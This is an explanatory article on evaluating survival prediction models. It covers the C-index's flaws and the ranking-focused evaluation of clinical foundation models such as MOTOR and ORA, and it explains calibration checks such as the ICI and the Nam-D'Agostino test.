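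A high C-index doesn't always show that a model ranks patients correctly for the question at hand. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, set a minimum requirement for evaluating predictions of risk by a fixed time, which is that no other score based on the same information should beat the true risk. The C-index doesn't meet this requirement, because another score can have a higher C-index than the true risk.

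In an invented illness, for example, 40% of patients who have surgery die within a year, all in the first month. Of those who take a drug instead, 50% die within a year, all in the last month. The drug patients have the higher one-year risk, so a correct model ranks them higher. We then draw one patient from each group and follow both for a year.

- The surgery patient dies first in 40% of such pairs.
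- The drug patient dies first in 30% of them, because the drug patient must die (50%) and the surgery patient must have survived (60%).

At least one patient dies within the year in 70% of the pairs. Ranking patients by their true one-year risk is correct in 30 of every 70 such pairs (43%), while the opposite ranking is correct in 57%. The C-index is higher for the wrong model because it also counts pairs in which both patients die within the year, and scores them by who died first, which has no bearing on one-year risk.

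The AUC at a one-year horizon, which Blythe and colleagues used for their night-shift list, compares only patients who died within the year with patients who survived it. In 30% of all pairs, only the drug patient died within the year, and in 20% only the surgery patient did. The true ranking puts the drug patient at higher risk, so it is right in 60% of the pairs the AUC compares.

Blanche and colleagues constructed a purer case, in which a marker affects when events happen but everybody has the same true risk, about 63%, by the horizon. The true risks can't rank anyone and have a C-index of 50%. A Cox model based on the marker reaches 61.9%, although the differences in risk that it predicts at the horizon don't exist. Ending follow-up at the horizon makes matters worse, with a score of 67.9% for the marker. (The paper has high marker values ranked as high risk. With its formula, events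 tend to come first in patients with low values, so the ranking has to run the other way to score above 50%.)

They also prove that the problem can't arise if, for any two patients, the one with the higher hazard at one time has the higher hazard at all times. The true risk then gets the best possible C-index. Proportional hazards guarantee this ordering, but the condition concerns the disease, not the model, and no one can fully verify it from data. They therefore recommend the AUC at the horizon, which doesn't need the condition. In *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk*, Gandy and Matcham (2022) instead propose a C-index designed to be proper when patients' risks change over time.

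The AUC still measures only ranking, so doubling every predicted risk would not change it if all the risks were small. Blanche and colleagues limit their criticism to predictions for a fixed horizon, and accept that the C-index may be useful when the aim is to predict the order of events.

### Pairs with nearly equal risk

So far, the C-index has made models look better than they are. It can also make them look worse, according to Hartman, Kim and colleagues in *Pitfalls of the concordance index for survival outcomes* (2023). They argue that the index's known weaknesses become more serious when the outcome is a time instead of a yes or no.

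When the outcome is an event time, almost any two patients form a pair, whereas a yes-or-no outcome only pairs a patient who had the event with one who didn't. If two women with similar risks relapse on consecutive days, the C-index still scores the model on whether it ranked them in the right order. It also gives half a point to any pair with tied risk scores. As Monod explains in a summary of these pitfalls, a tie may be sensible if the two patients had similar outcomes and a serious failure if one relapsed years before the other, but both ties get the same half point.

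Under proportional hazards, if one patient's hazard is $k$ times another's, she has the event first with probability $k/(1+k)$. That probability is 52% if her hazard is 10% higher and 67% if it is double. Even a model that ranks patients by their true hazards can do no better on such pairs. So in a population where nobody's hazard is more than twice anybody else's, no model can have a true C-index above 0.67.

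That makes a universal threshold hard to defend. According to Statistics Views' *Lay abstract for Statistics in Medicine article*, influential guidelines have recommended a C-index above 0.7 before doctors use a model, and journal reviewers often demand a high value too. Hartman and colleagues call the 0.7 threshold arbitrary and show that it would rule out many useful models.

Hartman and Richards (2026), in *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models*, measured how little the C-index can respond to a strong predictor. They simulated 10,000 datasets of 250 patients for each of several settings, and compared a Cox model that had only a weak predictor with one that also had a strong predictor. When the strong predictor followed a bell curve, adding it raised the average C-index from 0.54 to 0.73. When most patients had similar, low values and a few had very high ones, the average rose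 only from 0.55 to 0.61, though each unit of the predictor had the same effect on the hazard. *A cautionary note on two measures of explained variation in survival analysis* reports that the C-index can fall when researchers add a significant predictor to a correct model, even without censoring or ties.

Hartman and Richards then used a well-known set of breast cancer records from Rotterdam. A model based on age, menopausal status and hormone therapy had a C-index of 0.53 for predicting recurrence. Adding two strong predictors, the number of affected lymph nodes and the level of a hormone receptor, raised it to 0.64, still below the 0.7 threshold. As an alternative, they plot the probability that a pair of patients is ordered correctly against the difference between their risk scores. The curve showed little improvement for pairs with similar scores, but concordance above 80% for pairs with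 very different scores.

This detail is useful, although it depends on an assumed shape for the curve. The concordance index of 0.64 is still correct, because most pairs in those records are hard to order. The new curve also relates risk scores to the order of events, so it doesn't show how many months pass before an event.

Another approach is to ignore pairs whose events are close together. Devlin and Heller's *Concordance probability as a meaningful contrast across disparate survival times* (2021) requires the two survival times to differ by at least an amount the analyst chooses. If we count only pairs of women known to have relapsed more than five months apart, Model B's single mistake is excluded, because those two relapses were four months apart. Both models then score 1.00. Hartman and Richards object that Devlin and Heller's estimate depends on having a correct survival model, and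 that a doctor making a prediction doesn't yet know how far apart two patients' events will be.

### When the versions pick different winners

To calculate Harrell's or Uno's C for a model that produces survival curves, a researcher has to reduce each curve to a single number. Sonabend, Bender and Vollmer (2021), in *Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures*, show that which model scores higher can depend on this reduction and on the version of C used. They compared a Cox model with a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, on one dataset about rats. The Cox model scored higher on Antolini's version, by 0.852 to 0.757. When they summed each curve's cumulative hazard into a risk score and used Harrell's version, the forest scored higher, by 0.878 to 0.859. By mixing versions, a researcher could report 0.897 for the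 forest against 0.861 for the Cox model and call both numbers "the C-index". They call such comparisons C-hacking, whether or not the researcher intends to mislead.

Rossi and colleagues found a similar conflict when they compared eight methods on three simulated and three clinical datasets. In the simulated data with strongly non-proportional hazards, a neural network called SurvTRACE scored 0.9 on Antolini's version of the index, about 0.1 higher than a method that assumes proportional hazards. On Harrell's version, which they calculated at three time points and averaged, the two methods scored about the same. In METABRIC, a set of breast cancer records, the methods that allow curves to cross had an advantage only on Antolini's version.

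They conclude that Harrell's version is unsuitable for such methods. This is convincing for the simulated data, where the ranking of patients changes over time. The clinical result is weaker evidence, because they had tuned every method to maximise Antolini's version.

In *The C-index Multiverse*, Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025) also used METABRIC, comparing five methods on 1,937 patients. DeepHit, another neural network, consistently came first on Antolini's version of the C-index and last on Harrell's and Uno's. They think this is probably because DeepHit's training rewards it for ordering patients in the way Antolini's version measures. Rossi and colleagues compared DeepHit with a different set of methods, and there it did not come first even on Antolini's version.

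The C-index also varies with the software used to calculate it. Sierra and colleagues compared packages in two programming languages and found differences in how they treat ties, calculate censoring weights and set the time limit. These differences are often not clearly documented. One package, pysurvival, reports the larger of $\hat C$ and $1 - \hat C$, so a model that ranked patients largely backwards, with a C-index of 0.1, would appear to have a C-index of 0.9.

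Different versions of the C-index can give very different values for the same model. For a Cox model of kidney cancer recurrence with 17 years of follow-up, Blanche and colleagues obtained 0.82 with Harrell's version and 0.67 with Uno's. A published C-index therefore means little unless the researchers state the version, the time limit, how they treated ties and how they turned survival curves into risk scores.

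### What a high C-index establishes

In practice, models that rank well may also do well on other measures. Lillelund and colleagues discuss this as an argument for using the C-index as a general-purpose score. Rossi and colleagues provide some support for it, finding a correlation of 0.87 between Antolini's version of the C-index and the Brier score across their methods and datasets.

The correlation is strong, but the C-index and the Brier score should agree to some extent because the Brier score rewards good ranking as well as good calibration. Some of the correlation may also arise because some datasets are easier to predict on any measure. A correlation across methods also doesn't show that a particular method with a good C-index has a good Brier score. DeepHit had the worst Brier score in all but one dataset, and its C-index would not have revealed this. Even a good Brier score doesn't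 measure error in months.

A high C-index shows that the risk scores contain real information about the order of events. If a model has a C-index of 0.85 on patients outside its training data, the patient with the higher risk score had the event first in 85% of comparable pairs. This is the right kind of evidence for a decision that depends only on rank. However, it applies only to the population tested. Adding many patients at very low risk would create pairs that are easy to rank and raise the index without improving the model.

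Good ranking is also valuable because it is hard to add later. *Equitable Discrimination in Survival Prediction* (2025) notes that researchers can recalibrate a model with poor probabilities but cannot fix poor discrimination as readily. In the example of the five women, halving all of Model A's predictions makes them exactly right for the four observed relapses, while no increasing function can put Model B's first two women in the correct order. However, researchers need observed relapse times to discover that halving is the right correction, and Model A's C-index is 1.00 both before and after it.

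## How clinical foundation models came to be judged by ranking

Developers of large health-record models rarely compare predicted event times with observed ones, even when they built the model to estimate those times. They usually report a C-index first and sometimes report nothing else. MOTOR, the earliest of these models, is a partial exception because its developers also tested its predicted probabilities, though in an appendix and on a sample in which events were far more common than in real life. They did not measure how many months off its predictions were.

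### How MOTOR models time

In *MOTOR* (2023), Steinberg, Fries and colleagues describe what they call the first foundation model for medical time-to-event prediction. They trained one version on the records of an academic medical centre with 2.7 million patients and another on the insurance claims of 55 million people. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

At each point in a patient's record, the model predicts how long it will be until each of 8,192 medical codes next appears. If a code never appears again before the record ends, that prediction counts as censored. A Transformer, the network design behind most language models, first condenses the patient's history into a list of numbers called a representation. From this, MOTOR calculates a hazard for each code in each of 8 or 16 successive periods, and treats the hazard as constant within a period.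 Statisticians call this a piecewise exponential model. Its survival curve is

$$S(t) = \exp\Big(-\sum_p \lambda_p\, u_p(t)\Big),$$

where $\lambda_p$ is the hazard in period $p$ and $u_p(t)$ is the part of that period that falls before time $t$. In training, each period contributes a factor $\lambda_p^{\delta_p} e^{-\lambda_p U_p}$ to the likelihood. Here $U_p$ is the time for which the patient was under observation in the period, and $\delta_p$ is 1 if the event happened in it and 0 otherwise.

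Suppose such a model predicts that the man discharged on 1 March has a heart attack hazard of 0.03 per month for six months and 0.01 per month after that (invented figures). His one-year risk is $1 - e^{-0.24}$, or 21%, and his median event time is 57 months. If he has a heart attack at month 8, the likelihood is $e^{-0.18} \times 0.01\,e^{-0.02}$. If his follow-up ends at month 8 without one, the likelihood is the same but without the factor of 0.01. Training thus raises the predicted hazard in periods when events happen and lowers it in periods when they don't.

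The model learns from event times, and one can estimate the median time until an event from its output. Steinberg and colleagues list this among the advantages of such models over yes-or-no classification.

To predict something new, a user can keep the network fixed and fit only one new set of coefficients, called a linear probe. The user can instead fine-tune the network, adjusting every weight by training on the new task.

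### Nineteen tasks and a 4.6% gain

Steinberg and colleagues tested MOTOR on 19 tasks. In six, the model predicted the time until a first diagnosis code for coeliac disease, heart attack, lupus, fatty liver disease, pancreatic cancer or stroke. In the other 13, it predicted the time until a radiology note mentioned a finding such as a fracture or pneumonia. Each prediction started from the end of a randomly chosen visit, after at least a year of recorded history.

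The main result was a 4.6% improvement in the time-dependent C statistic, the version by Heagerty and Zheng that averages the AUC over time. This appears to be a relative gain, since the published scores average about 0.85 for MOTOR and 0.81 for a random survival forest, which the researchers treat as the strongest rival. They also trained a version to predict only the next code. In the hospital data, it scored 0.857 for stroke, compared with 0.875 for the version trained on event times, so learning about time improved the ranking.

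Besides ranking, MOTOR's developers reported the integrated Brier score and the Nam-D'Agostino statistic, a calibration measure that compares predicted with observed survival in groups of patients with similar predictions. In June 2025, Lillelund and colleagues circulated a first version of their critique, titled *Stop Chasing the C-index*, which argued that many survival models are "incorrectly evaluated" and that most evaluations rely on concordance. That charge is too broad for MOTOR, but the 2026 version's narrower complaint about mismatched goals and measures does apply, because nobody checked the median times that MOTOR can produce.

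The extra measures proved useful. These are the results for lupus, where lower is better in the last two columns:

| Data | Model | Time-dependent C | Calibration error | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Random survival forest | 0.787 | 0.095 | 0.118 |
| Hospital | MOTOR without pretraining | 0.803 | 23.882 | 0.132 |
| Hospital | MOTOR, fine-tuned | 0.863 | 0.109 | 0.103 |
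| Claims | DeepHit | 0.809 | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| Claims | DeepSurv | 0.809 | 20.001 | 0.126 |
| Claims | MOTOR, fine-tuned | 0.838 | 0.014 | 0.093 |

DeepHit and DeepSurv, a neural version of Cox regression, have the same C statistic in the claims data, but DeepSurv's calibration error is more than 200 times as large. A group with predicted survival of 90% and observed survival of 85% adds about 0.03 to this error, while a group with predicted survival of 99.9% and observed survival of 90% adds nearly 10. Values above 20 therefore suggest that a model predicted survival very close to 0% or 100% for some patients and was wrong. MOTOR without pretraining had the same problem in the hospital data, although it ranked patients better than the random survival forest did.

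A pretrained version of MOTOR had the best Brier score for all six diagnoses in both databases. For heart attack in the hospital data, for example, the fine-tuned model scored 0.097 and the best competing model scored 0.115. A pretrained version had the smallest calibration error in only six of the twelve comparisons and tied for the smallest in a seventh, and Steinberg and colleagues say that the improvements in calibration were not statistically significant.

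The Nam-D'Agostino statistic covers only one horizon, the median time of the observed events, which was about six months for heart attack in the hospital data. The Brier score and calibration results cover only the six diagnoses. The researchers reported only the C statistic for the 13 radiology tasks, the test on later patients, the transfer to another hospital and the comparison of demographic groups.

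The presentation also gave the probabilities less prominence. The abstract mentions only the C statistic. The main text refers readers to the appendix for "comprehensive calibration metrics" and gives Harrell's C-index as an example, although that index does not measure calibration. In the claims data, the confidence intervals for five of the seven Brier score comparisons are identical to those for the C statistic. This looks like a copying error, and it leaves the claim of statistical significance unsupported for those five comparisons.

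### Dropping most of the censored patients

The larger problem with MOTOR's calibration results is that events were much more common in the sample than in the hospital data. Each task would have produced millions of examples, almost all of them censored, and most of the rival methods couldn't handle that many. The researchers therefore kept only about four randomly chosen censored patients for each patient who had the event. The heart attack task had 2,815 patients with a heart attack and 11,260 without, a rate of 20%. If the original pool held even one million people, the rate there was about 0.3%.

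Steinberg and colleagues did not correct for this before scoring the probabilities. They trained and tested every model on the reduced samples. They considered weighting the remaining censored patients to account for the missing ones, but found that extreme weights made training unstable. They list the resulting bias among the study's limitations.

Their appendix derives the size of the distortion. If a fraction $d$ of censored patients is missing, the hazard in the sample, $\tilde h(t)$, is related to the true hazard $h(t)$ by

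$$\frac{\tilde h(t)}{h(t)} = \frac{1}{1 - d\,\Pr(C < E \mid C > t,\ E > t)}.$$

The probability in the denominator is the chance that a patient still under observation at time $t$ will leave before having the event. This probability is close to 1 for a rare event, so when $d$ is also close to 1, the sample hazard is many times too high.

In an invented example, two types of patient have constant heart attack hazards of 0.001 and 0.01 per year. Both leave observation at a rate of 0.2 per year, and the researchers keep 1% of the censored patients.

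| | True one-year risk | One-year risk in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk patient | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Higher-risk patient | 1.0% | 16% |

With constant hazards and a common rate $c$ of leaving, dropping censored patients does not change the order of patients' risks, because the sample hazard, $h(h+c)/(h+(1-d)c)$, always increases with $h$. But it makes the first patient's risk 65 times too high and the second's 16 times too high, so no single correction factor would fix both. A model could get an excellent calibration score on this sample and still be badly wrong about the hospital's actual patients.

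The researchers argue that the bias affects all the models similarly and that they aimed to compare models. Lillelund and colleagues reply to a more general form of this argument that bias from censoring need not affect every model equally, especially if the models make different assumptions about why patients leave. The argument is stronger for MOTOR than in general because every model was trained and tested on the same reduced samples, which makes the comparison of C statistics fairly credible. Using the same samples does not correct the predicted probabilities for a patient in the clinic, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

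In a further experiment, the team fine-tuned MOTOR on samples with fewer and fewer events, until 98% of patients were censored instead of 80%, a tenfold drop in the share with an event. The C statistic fell by only about 1% on average, which shows that it depends little on how common an event is. For heart attack, it fell from 0.884 to 0.882. The team reported no calibration figures for this experiment.

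### ORA and the question of when

Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026), in *One Loss to Rule Them All*, set out to improve on MOTOR's training method. Their own method, ORA, predicts both when a code will next appear and what value will come with it, such as the result of a blood test. For each code, the model divides future time and possible values into bins and gives a probability to every combination. Write $P[k,l]$ for the probability that the code next appears in time bin $k$ with a value in bin $l$. A code that does appear, in bins $k$ and $l$, contributes $\log P[k,l]$ to the training objective. A code that hasn't appeared when the record ends, in time bin $K$, contributes

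$$\log\Big(1 - \sum_{k \le K}\sum_l P[k,l]\Big),$$

which rewards the model for having given little probability to an appearance before then. The best of the four settings they tried used eight time bins, with boundaries that depend on how soon each code tends to appear.

Jing and colleagues justify their time-to-event tests by noting that clinical decisions often depend on when an event is expected as well as whether it will occur. They predicted the time from hospital discharge to a first diagnosis of heart attack, stroke or fatty liver disease in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and added coeliac disease at Columbia University's medical centre. ORA's average C-index was 0.815 on MIMIC-IV and 0.755 at Columbia. The appendix adds the C-index for each disease, but no calibration measure, Brier score or error in predicted event times.

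The comparison shows that training on event times helps. The same network trained only to predict the next code averaged 0.735 and 0.674. The evidence that ORA outperforms other time-based methods is much weaker. A version trained on times but not values averaged 0.817 on MIMIC-IV, slightly above ORA. At Columbia, a competing model, SurvivEHR, averaged 0.753 in the team's re-test, and the uncertainty on each disease was about 0.01 to 0.03.

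The test also scored predictions from DeepHit models rather than ORA's own predictions of time. The researchers froze ORA's network, extracted each patient's representation and trained a separate DeepHit model on these representations for each disease. They scored the predictions with Antolini's version of the C-index, which DeepHit's training probably favours. DeepHit had poor Brier scores in the comparison by Rossi and colleagues. All the foundation models in the ORA test had the same kind of DeepHit model on top, so the comparison between them is fair, but 0.815 is the score of a representation combined with a method that is good at ranking.

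Jing and colleagues did calculate a mean absolute error, but for laboratory values, not event times. On MIMIC-IV, predictions of platelet counts based on ORA were off by an average of 56 units, compared with 25 for repeating the patient's last result. For creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the errors were 0.50 and 0.19. ORA did better for blood oxygen. Because the researchers measured error in the original units and included a simple baseline, readers can see where the foundation model improves on it and where it doesn't. The corresponding test for event times would compare the model with a forecast that gives every patient the same time.

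### What other models report

SurvivEHR, designed for primary care records, also predicts the time to the next event, along with any measurement that comes with it. Delphi-2M, published in *Nature* in 2025, predicts the time to the next event and its type. Jing and colleagues point out that training such models becomes unstable when events are recorded at the same moment, because the interval between them is zero. This is common in health records, where many entries carry only a date. MOTOR and ORA avoid this problem by predicting the time to each code separately.

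Chen, Pekis and Brown (2025), in *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction*, further trained general-purpose language models on the records of 1.2 million patients, mostly with cancer. Given a list of dated events, the model has to write the next one, and the researchers argue that it must therefore learn the expected timing of events. They tested this on cancer patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a hospital in New York. In early-stage pancreatic cancer, for example, the C-index for survival rose from 0.68 for the previous best method to 0.71. They describe such gains as progress in "temporal reasoning", but the C-index measures only ranking, which is not enough to support that claim.

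Chandak, Kondas and colleagues (2026) trained EveryQuery to estimate the probability that a given code will appear within a given window. The user chooses the code and the window, so the model can produce a probability for any horizon. To obtain a survival curve, the researchers combine its predictions about the event, the end of the record and the chance of still being at risk into a hazard at each time. Harrell's C-index averaged 0.803 on MIMIC-IV, 0.750 on a smaller set of intensive care records and 0.791 at a large academic medical centre.

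They also compared the survival curves with Kaplan-Meier estimates. This is only a limited check on the probabilities, because the average curve for a group can be right even if the curves for individual patients are too high or too low. Another test was whether the predictions were consistent, since the probability that a code appears within a window should never fall when the window gets longer. EveryQuery met this condition for 98.5% of combinations of patient and code on MIMIC-IV, but only 87.5% in the smaller dataset. A C-index based on one risk score per patient would not reveal these inconsistencies.

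| Model | Stated goal | Ranking measure | Check on probabilities | Error in event times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTOR (Steinberg and colleagues) | Time until any of thousands of coded events | Heagerty and Zheng's C; Harrell's C | Nam-D'Agostino and integrated Brier score, on six diagnoses in reduced samples | None |
| ORA (Jing and colleagues) | When events occur and with what values | Antolini's C | None | None; absolute error for laboratory values only |
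| SurvivEHR, as re-tested by Jing and colleagues | Time to the next event and its value | Antolini's C | None in the re-test | None in the re-test |
| Next-event prediction (Chen and colleagues) | The next event and its expected timing | C-index; AUC | None in the main results | None in the main results |
| EveryQuery (Chandak and colleagues) | Whether an event falls in any chosen window | Harrell's C; AUC | Survival curves against Kaplan-Meier estimates | None in the main results |

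Every team reports a C-index, but they use at least three versions of it, so the scores cannot be compared across papers. For heart attack on MIMIC-IV, MOTOR scored 0.850 in its developers' test and 0.811 in a test by Jing and colleagues. The two teams used different versions of the index, defined the patient group differently, and used different methods to turn the model's representation into a prediction.

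### Why researchers settled on ranking

No one has documented a decision to judge these models by ranking. The papers describe several practices that make ranking measures convenient, but it is an inference that this convenience explains the choice.

One of these practices is to test a model on many tasks and average the results. Steinberg and colleagues summarised MOTOR's performance on its 8,192 pretraining tasks as a median C statistic of 0.842 in the hospital data and 0.806 in the claims data. Chandak and colleagues averaged the AUC over 100 yes-or-no tasks at the academic medical centre. The tasks included predicting another outpatient visit within a year, which 73% of patients had, and death within a year, which occurred in only 1%.

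Measures of ranking can be averaged over such different tasks because their scale is the same for every task. Brier scores are harder to average because a forecast that gives every patient the average risk scores $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share who have the event. That is 0.197 for the outpatient visits and 0.0099 for the deaths, so the common event would dominate the average. Errors in days have a similar problem if one task is about leaving hospital and another about developing cancer.

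A simple solution to this difficulty is to rank the competing models on each task and then average their ranks. Jing and colleagues did this when they chose ORA's time bins. Pham, Cotugno and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation Interfaces for In-Context Tabular Foundation Models in Time-to-Event Prediction*, used both the C-index and the integrated Brier score on 74 datasets. Their models were for tabular data in general, not health records, but the study shows that probabilities can be scored across many tasks.

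Precedent probably mattered as well. In their 2025 preprint, Lillelund and colleagues cite a survey that found the C-index was the primary measure in over 80% of survival analysis studies published in leading statistical journals in 2023. Researchers who want to show that a new method improves on earlier ones need to use the same measure. Lillelund and colleagues speculate that researchers may also be trying to satisfy reviewers.

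Chen and colleagues' summary of MOTOR shows how a headline number passes from one paper to the next. They mention its 4 to 5% gain in C-index and its ability to learn from few labelled examples, but leave out its Brier scores and calibration results. A reader who knew MOTOR only from this summary would think its developers had tested ranking alone.

Evaluation habits also spread through shared benchmarks. ORA's seven yes-or-no tasks come from FoMoH, a 2025 benchmark of clinically meaningful tests for health-record models, built by an overlapping team. The tasks include predicting whether a patient dies in hospital, stays longer than seven days or returns within 30 days. Because these tasks have fixed horizons, they require a probability rather than a time. To their credit, Jing and colleagues added tests of event times, which they say earlier work had largely overlooked.

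The way researchers fit these models to particular tasks also separates ranking from timing. MOTOR's linear probe, ORA's tests and the next-event model all put a small model, or head, on top of a frozen representation. The head turns the representation's information about the patient into probabilities. Pham and colleagues compared several heads on the same frozen networks. A Cox head did especially well on the integrated Brier score in larger datasets, whereas a DeepHit head did relatively better on the C-index than on the Brier score. In their set-up, the pretrained network receives information on whether each example patient had the event, but only the head uses the event times. A weak result on timing may therefore come from the head, which gives developers of large models a reason to treat timing as outside their responsibility.

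Dropping censored patients has a more direct effect because it changes how common an event is in the data. Researchers can still interpret a C statistic in the usual way, but absolute probabilities no longer describe any real group of patients. Steinberg and colleagues documented what they dropped and why. They don't say that this led them to emphasise the C statistic, but it would have been a sensible reason.

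Models that predict by simulation are also limited by the number of futures they simulate. The one that Chandak and colleagues used for comparison estimates each probability from only 20 simulated futures, so the result is always a multiple of 5%. If a patient's true risk is 1%, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 futures contains the event and the predicted risk is zero. This harms calibration, and also ranking, because many patients end up tied at zero. It may explain part of EveryQuery's advantage for rare events, which was largest where simulation is least precise.

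### The defence that these are tests of representations

Developers of these models have a reasonable answer to much of this criticism. They are testing whether pretraining produces useful representations, and they don't intend the forecasts to be used on patients. The papers give this some support. Steinberg and colleagues released MOTOR for research only, under a licence that forbids using it to guide medical care. Jing and colleagues describe their experiments as a study of how the training method affects the representation. Any hospital that adopted such a model would also have to adapt it to its own patients, and could correct the probabilities then. On this view, the main question is whether the representation contains information about risk, and a C-index from a simple head is a quick way to find out.

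This justifies using the C-index and explains why a mean absolute error from a makeshift head would be hard to interpret, but it doesn't cover everything the researchers conclude. Steinberg and colleagues credit MOTOR with "strong ranking and calibration performance", which is a statement about predictions. Jing and colleagues justify their tests by the needs of clinical decisions.

Ranking can also be an incomplete way to compare representations. Two representations might rank patients equally well even if only one distinguishes a patient whose risk is concentrated in the next month from one whose risk is spread over ten years. That difference matters when choosing a representation for a task that depends on timing.

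MOTOR's results show that the choice of measure matters even when models share the same pretraining. Fine-tuning equalled or beat the linear probe on the C statistic in all twelve combinations of diagnosis and database. The linear probe had the smaller calibration error in ten of the twelve, though the difference was statistically significant in only three. A team that looked only at ranking would choose fine-tuning every time and might not notice that the linear probe, which takes less compute, gave probabilities at least as good.

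The MOTOR researchers compared their two pretraining methods by the C statistic, but the piecewise exponential likelihood, which they already used in training, would have been a more suitable test. It depends on when each event happens, and it is a proper score under the conditions that Rindt and colleagues set out. Calculating it on patients outside the training data would show whether one representation supports better predictions of event times than another. The likelihood is hard to interpret on its own and not easy to compare between models that divide time differently, but these drawbacks wouldn't have mattered much here if the researchers had fitted the same piecewise exponential head to both methods.

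## Checking predicted probabilities against what happened

If a model gives 200 patients a 10% risk of relapse within a year, about 20 of them should relapse within that year. Checking this takes little more than counting, and it exposes errors that don't affect the order of patients or, therefore, the C-index. Evaluators can compare predictions with outcomes at one time point or across the whole survival curve, or use scores that measure both calibration and discrimination. All these checks require patients whose data wasn't used to train the model. They reveal a good deal about the accuracy of predicted timing, though they don't measure the error in months.

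### Expected and observed events at one horizon

Suppose a hospital sorts 1,000 patients into five groups of 200 by their predicted one-year risk of relapse, follows all of them for the full year, and finds that the observed risk in every group is twice the predicted risk.

| Predicted one-year risk | Expected events | Observed events | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 8 | 4% |
| 5% | 10 | 20 | 10% |
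| 10% | 20 | 40 | 20% |
| 20% | 40 | 80 | 40% |
| 40% | 80 | 160 | 80% |
| **All patients: 15.4%** | **154** | **308** | **30.8%** |

The simplest summary is the observed-to-expected ratio, 308/154, or 2.0. A ratio of 1 would mean the model predicted the right number of events. The groups are still in the correct order, so a ranking measure would not detect this error.

The ratio also gives some information about timing. If the hazard is constant, the predicted one-year risk of 40% implies a median time to relapse of about 16 months, while the observed risk of 80% implies about 5 months, so patients in the highest group relapse much sooner than the model predicted. But the ratio doesn't show when in the year they relapse, since 160 relapses in the first month would count the same as 160 in the last.

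A ratio of 1 can also hide large errors. A model that predicted a 30.8% risk for everybody would get the total exactly right, although its prediction would be far too high for the first group and far too low for the last. Evaluators therefore need to compare predicted and observed risks at each level of risk. If some patients leave before the horizon, evaluators can't simply count events, so they usually estimate each group's observed risk as one minus its Kaplan-Meier survival estimate.

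### Calibration curves and their summaries

A calibration curve plots observed risk against predicted risk, so perfect predictions lie on the diagonal. The five groups in the example lie well above it.

Groups are a crude way to draw the curve, because patients with quite different predictions may share one. *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models*, a study of how to keep risk models up to date, avoids groups by calculating a pseudo-value for each patient:

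$$\hat\theta_i = n\hat\theta - (n-1)\hat\theta_{-i}.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the estimated risk in the whole cohort of $n$ patients, and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is the same estimate without patient $i$. If nobody leaves the study early, the pseudo-value is 1 for a patient who had the event by the horizon and 0 for anyone else. If some patients do leave early, every patient still gets a pseudo-value, and the analyst can draw a smooth curve through these values.

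Another method is to fit a flexible survival model with the predicted risk as its only input. Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren (2020) studied the resulting calibration curves in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models*. When the model was misspecified, the curves from hazard regression tended to be closer to the true calibration curve.

The integrated calibration index, or ICI, reduces the curve to one number, the average gap between predicted and observed risk:

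$$\mathrm{ICI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\hat p_i - \hat o(\hat p_i)\big|,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is a patient's predicted risk and $\hat o(\hat p_i)$ is the height of the calibration curve at that risk. In the example the gaps are 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percentage points, so the ICI is 15.4 points. The researchers behind *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, who worked with records from Ontario, found smoothing too slow to compute and averaged the gaps over 100 bins instead. They also warn against reading too much into a part of the curve with few patients.

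The ICI is easy to understand but needs to be interpreted alongside the event rate. If a model predicts a 1% risk for patients whose true risk is 2%, the ICI is only one percentage point, yet the model predicts half as many events as occur. The observed-to-expected ratio of 2 shows this underprediction clearly.

Many papers also report a calibration intercept and slope. *Tutorial on survival modeling with applications to omics data* obtains them by fitting a straight line to the groups:

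$$\ln(-\ln S_{\mathrm{KM}}) = \alpha + \beta \ln(-\ln \hat S),$$

where $S_{\mathrm{KM}}$ is a group's observed survival at the horizon and $\hat S$ its predicted survival. A well-calibrated model has an intercept $\alpha$ of 0 and a slope $\beta$ of 1. In the example both are about 1.1. The slope shows that the predictions are spread out by roughly the right amount, and the positive intercept shows that they are too low throughout. Two numbers can't describe a calibration curve that bends, so they should accompany the plot, not replace it.

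### The grouped test

Haider and colleagues use the name 1-calibration for a statistical test at one horizon. The analyst sorts patients by predicted risk, divides them into groups, usually ten, and compares each group's average prediction $\bar p_j$ with its observed risk $o_j$. The version for censored data, by Nam and D'Agostino, takes $o_j$ from the group's Kaplan-Meier curve:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{n_j\,(o_j - \bar p_j)^2}{\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)},$$

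where $B$ is the number of groups and $n_j$ the number of patients in group $j$. If the predictions are correct, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom.

The five groups contribute 4.1, 10.5, 22.2, 50.0 and 133.3, for a total of 220. With four degrees of freedom, anything above 9.5 fails at the 5% level, so the model fails by a wide margin. (MOTOR's calibration errors are on a different scale, without the factor $n_j$. On that scale this model would score 1.1.)

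The formula treats each group's observed risk as though every patient had been followed to the prediction horizon. When many patients leave before then, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of that risk is less precise, and the statistic tends to be too large. *Reclassification calibration test for censored survival data* therefore recommends the Greenwood-Nam-D'Agostino test, which divides each squared difference between predicted and observed risk by the estimated variance of the Kaplan-Meier estimate. This test is also unstable when groups have very few events, so a common rule is to have at least five events in each group.

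The p-value depends heavily on the number of patients. Suppose the observed risks were a tenth higher than predicted, for example 11% instead of 10%. With 1,000 patients, the statistic would be 2.2 and the p-value 0.70, so the model would easily pass the test. With 10,000 patients and the same percentages, the statistic would be 22 and the p-value 0.0002, so the model would fail even though its predictions were no less accurate. A report should therefore give the size of the gaps between predicted and observed risks as well as the p-value.

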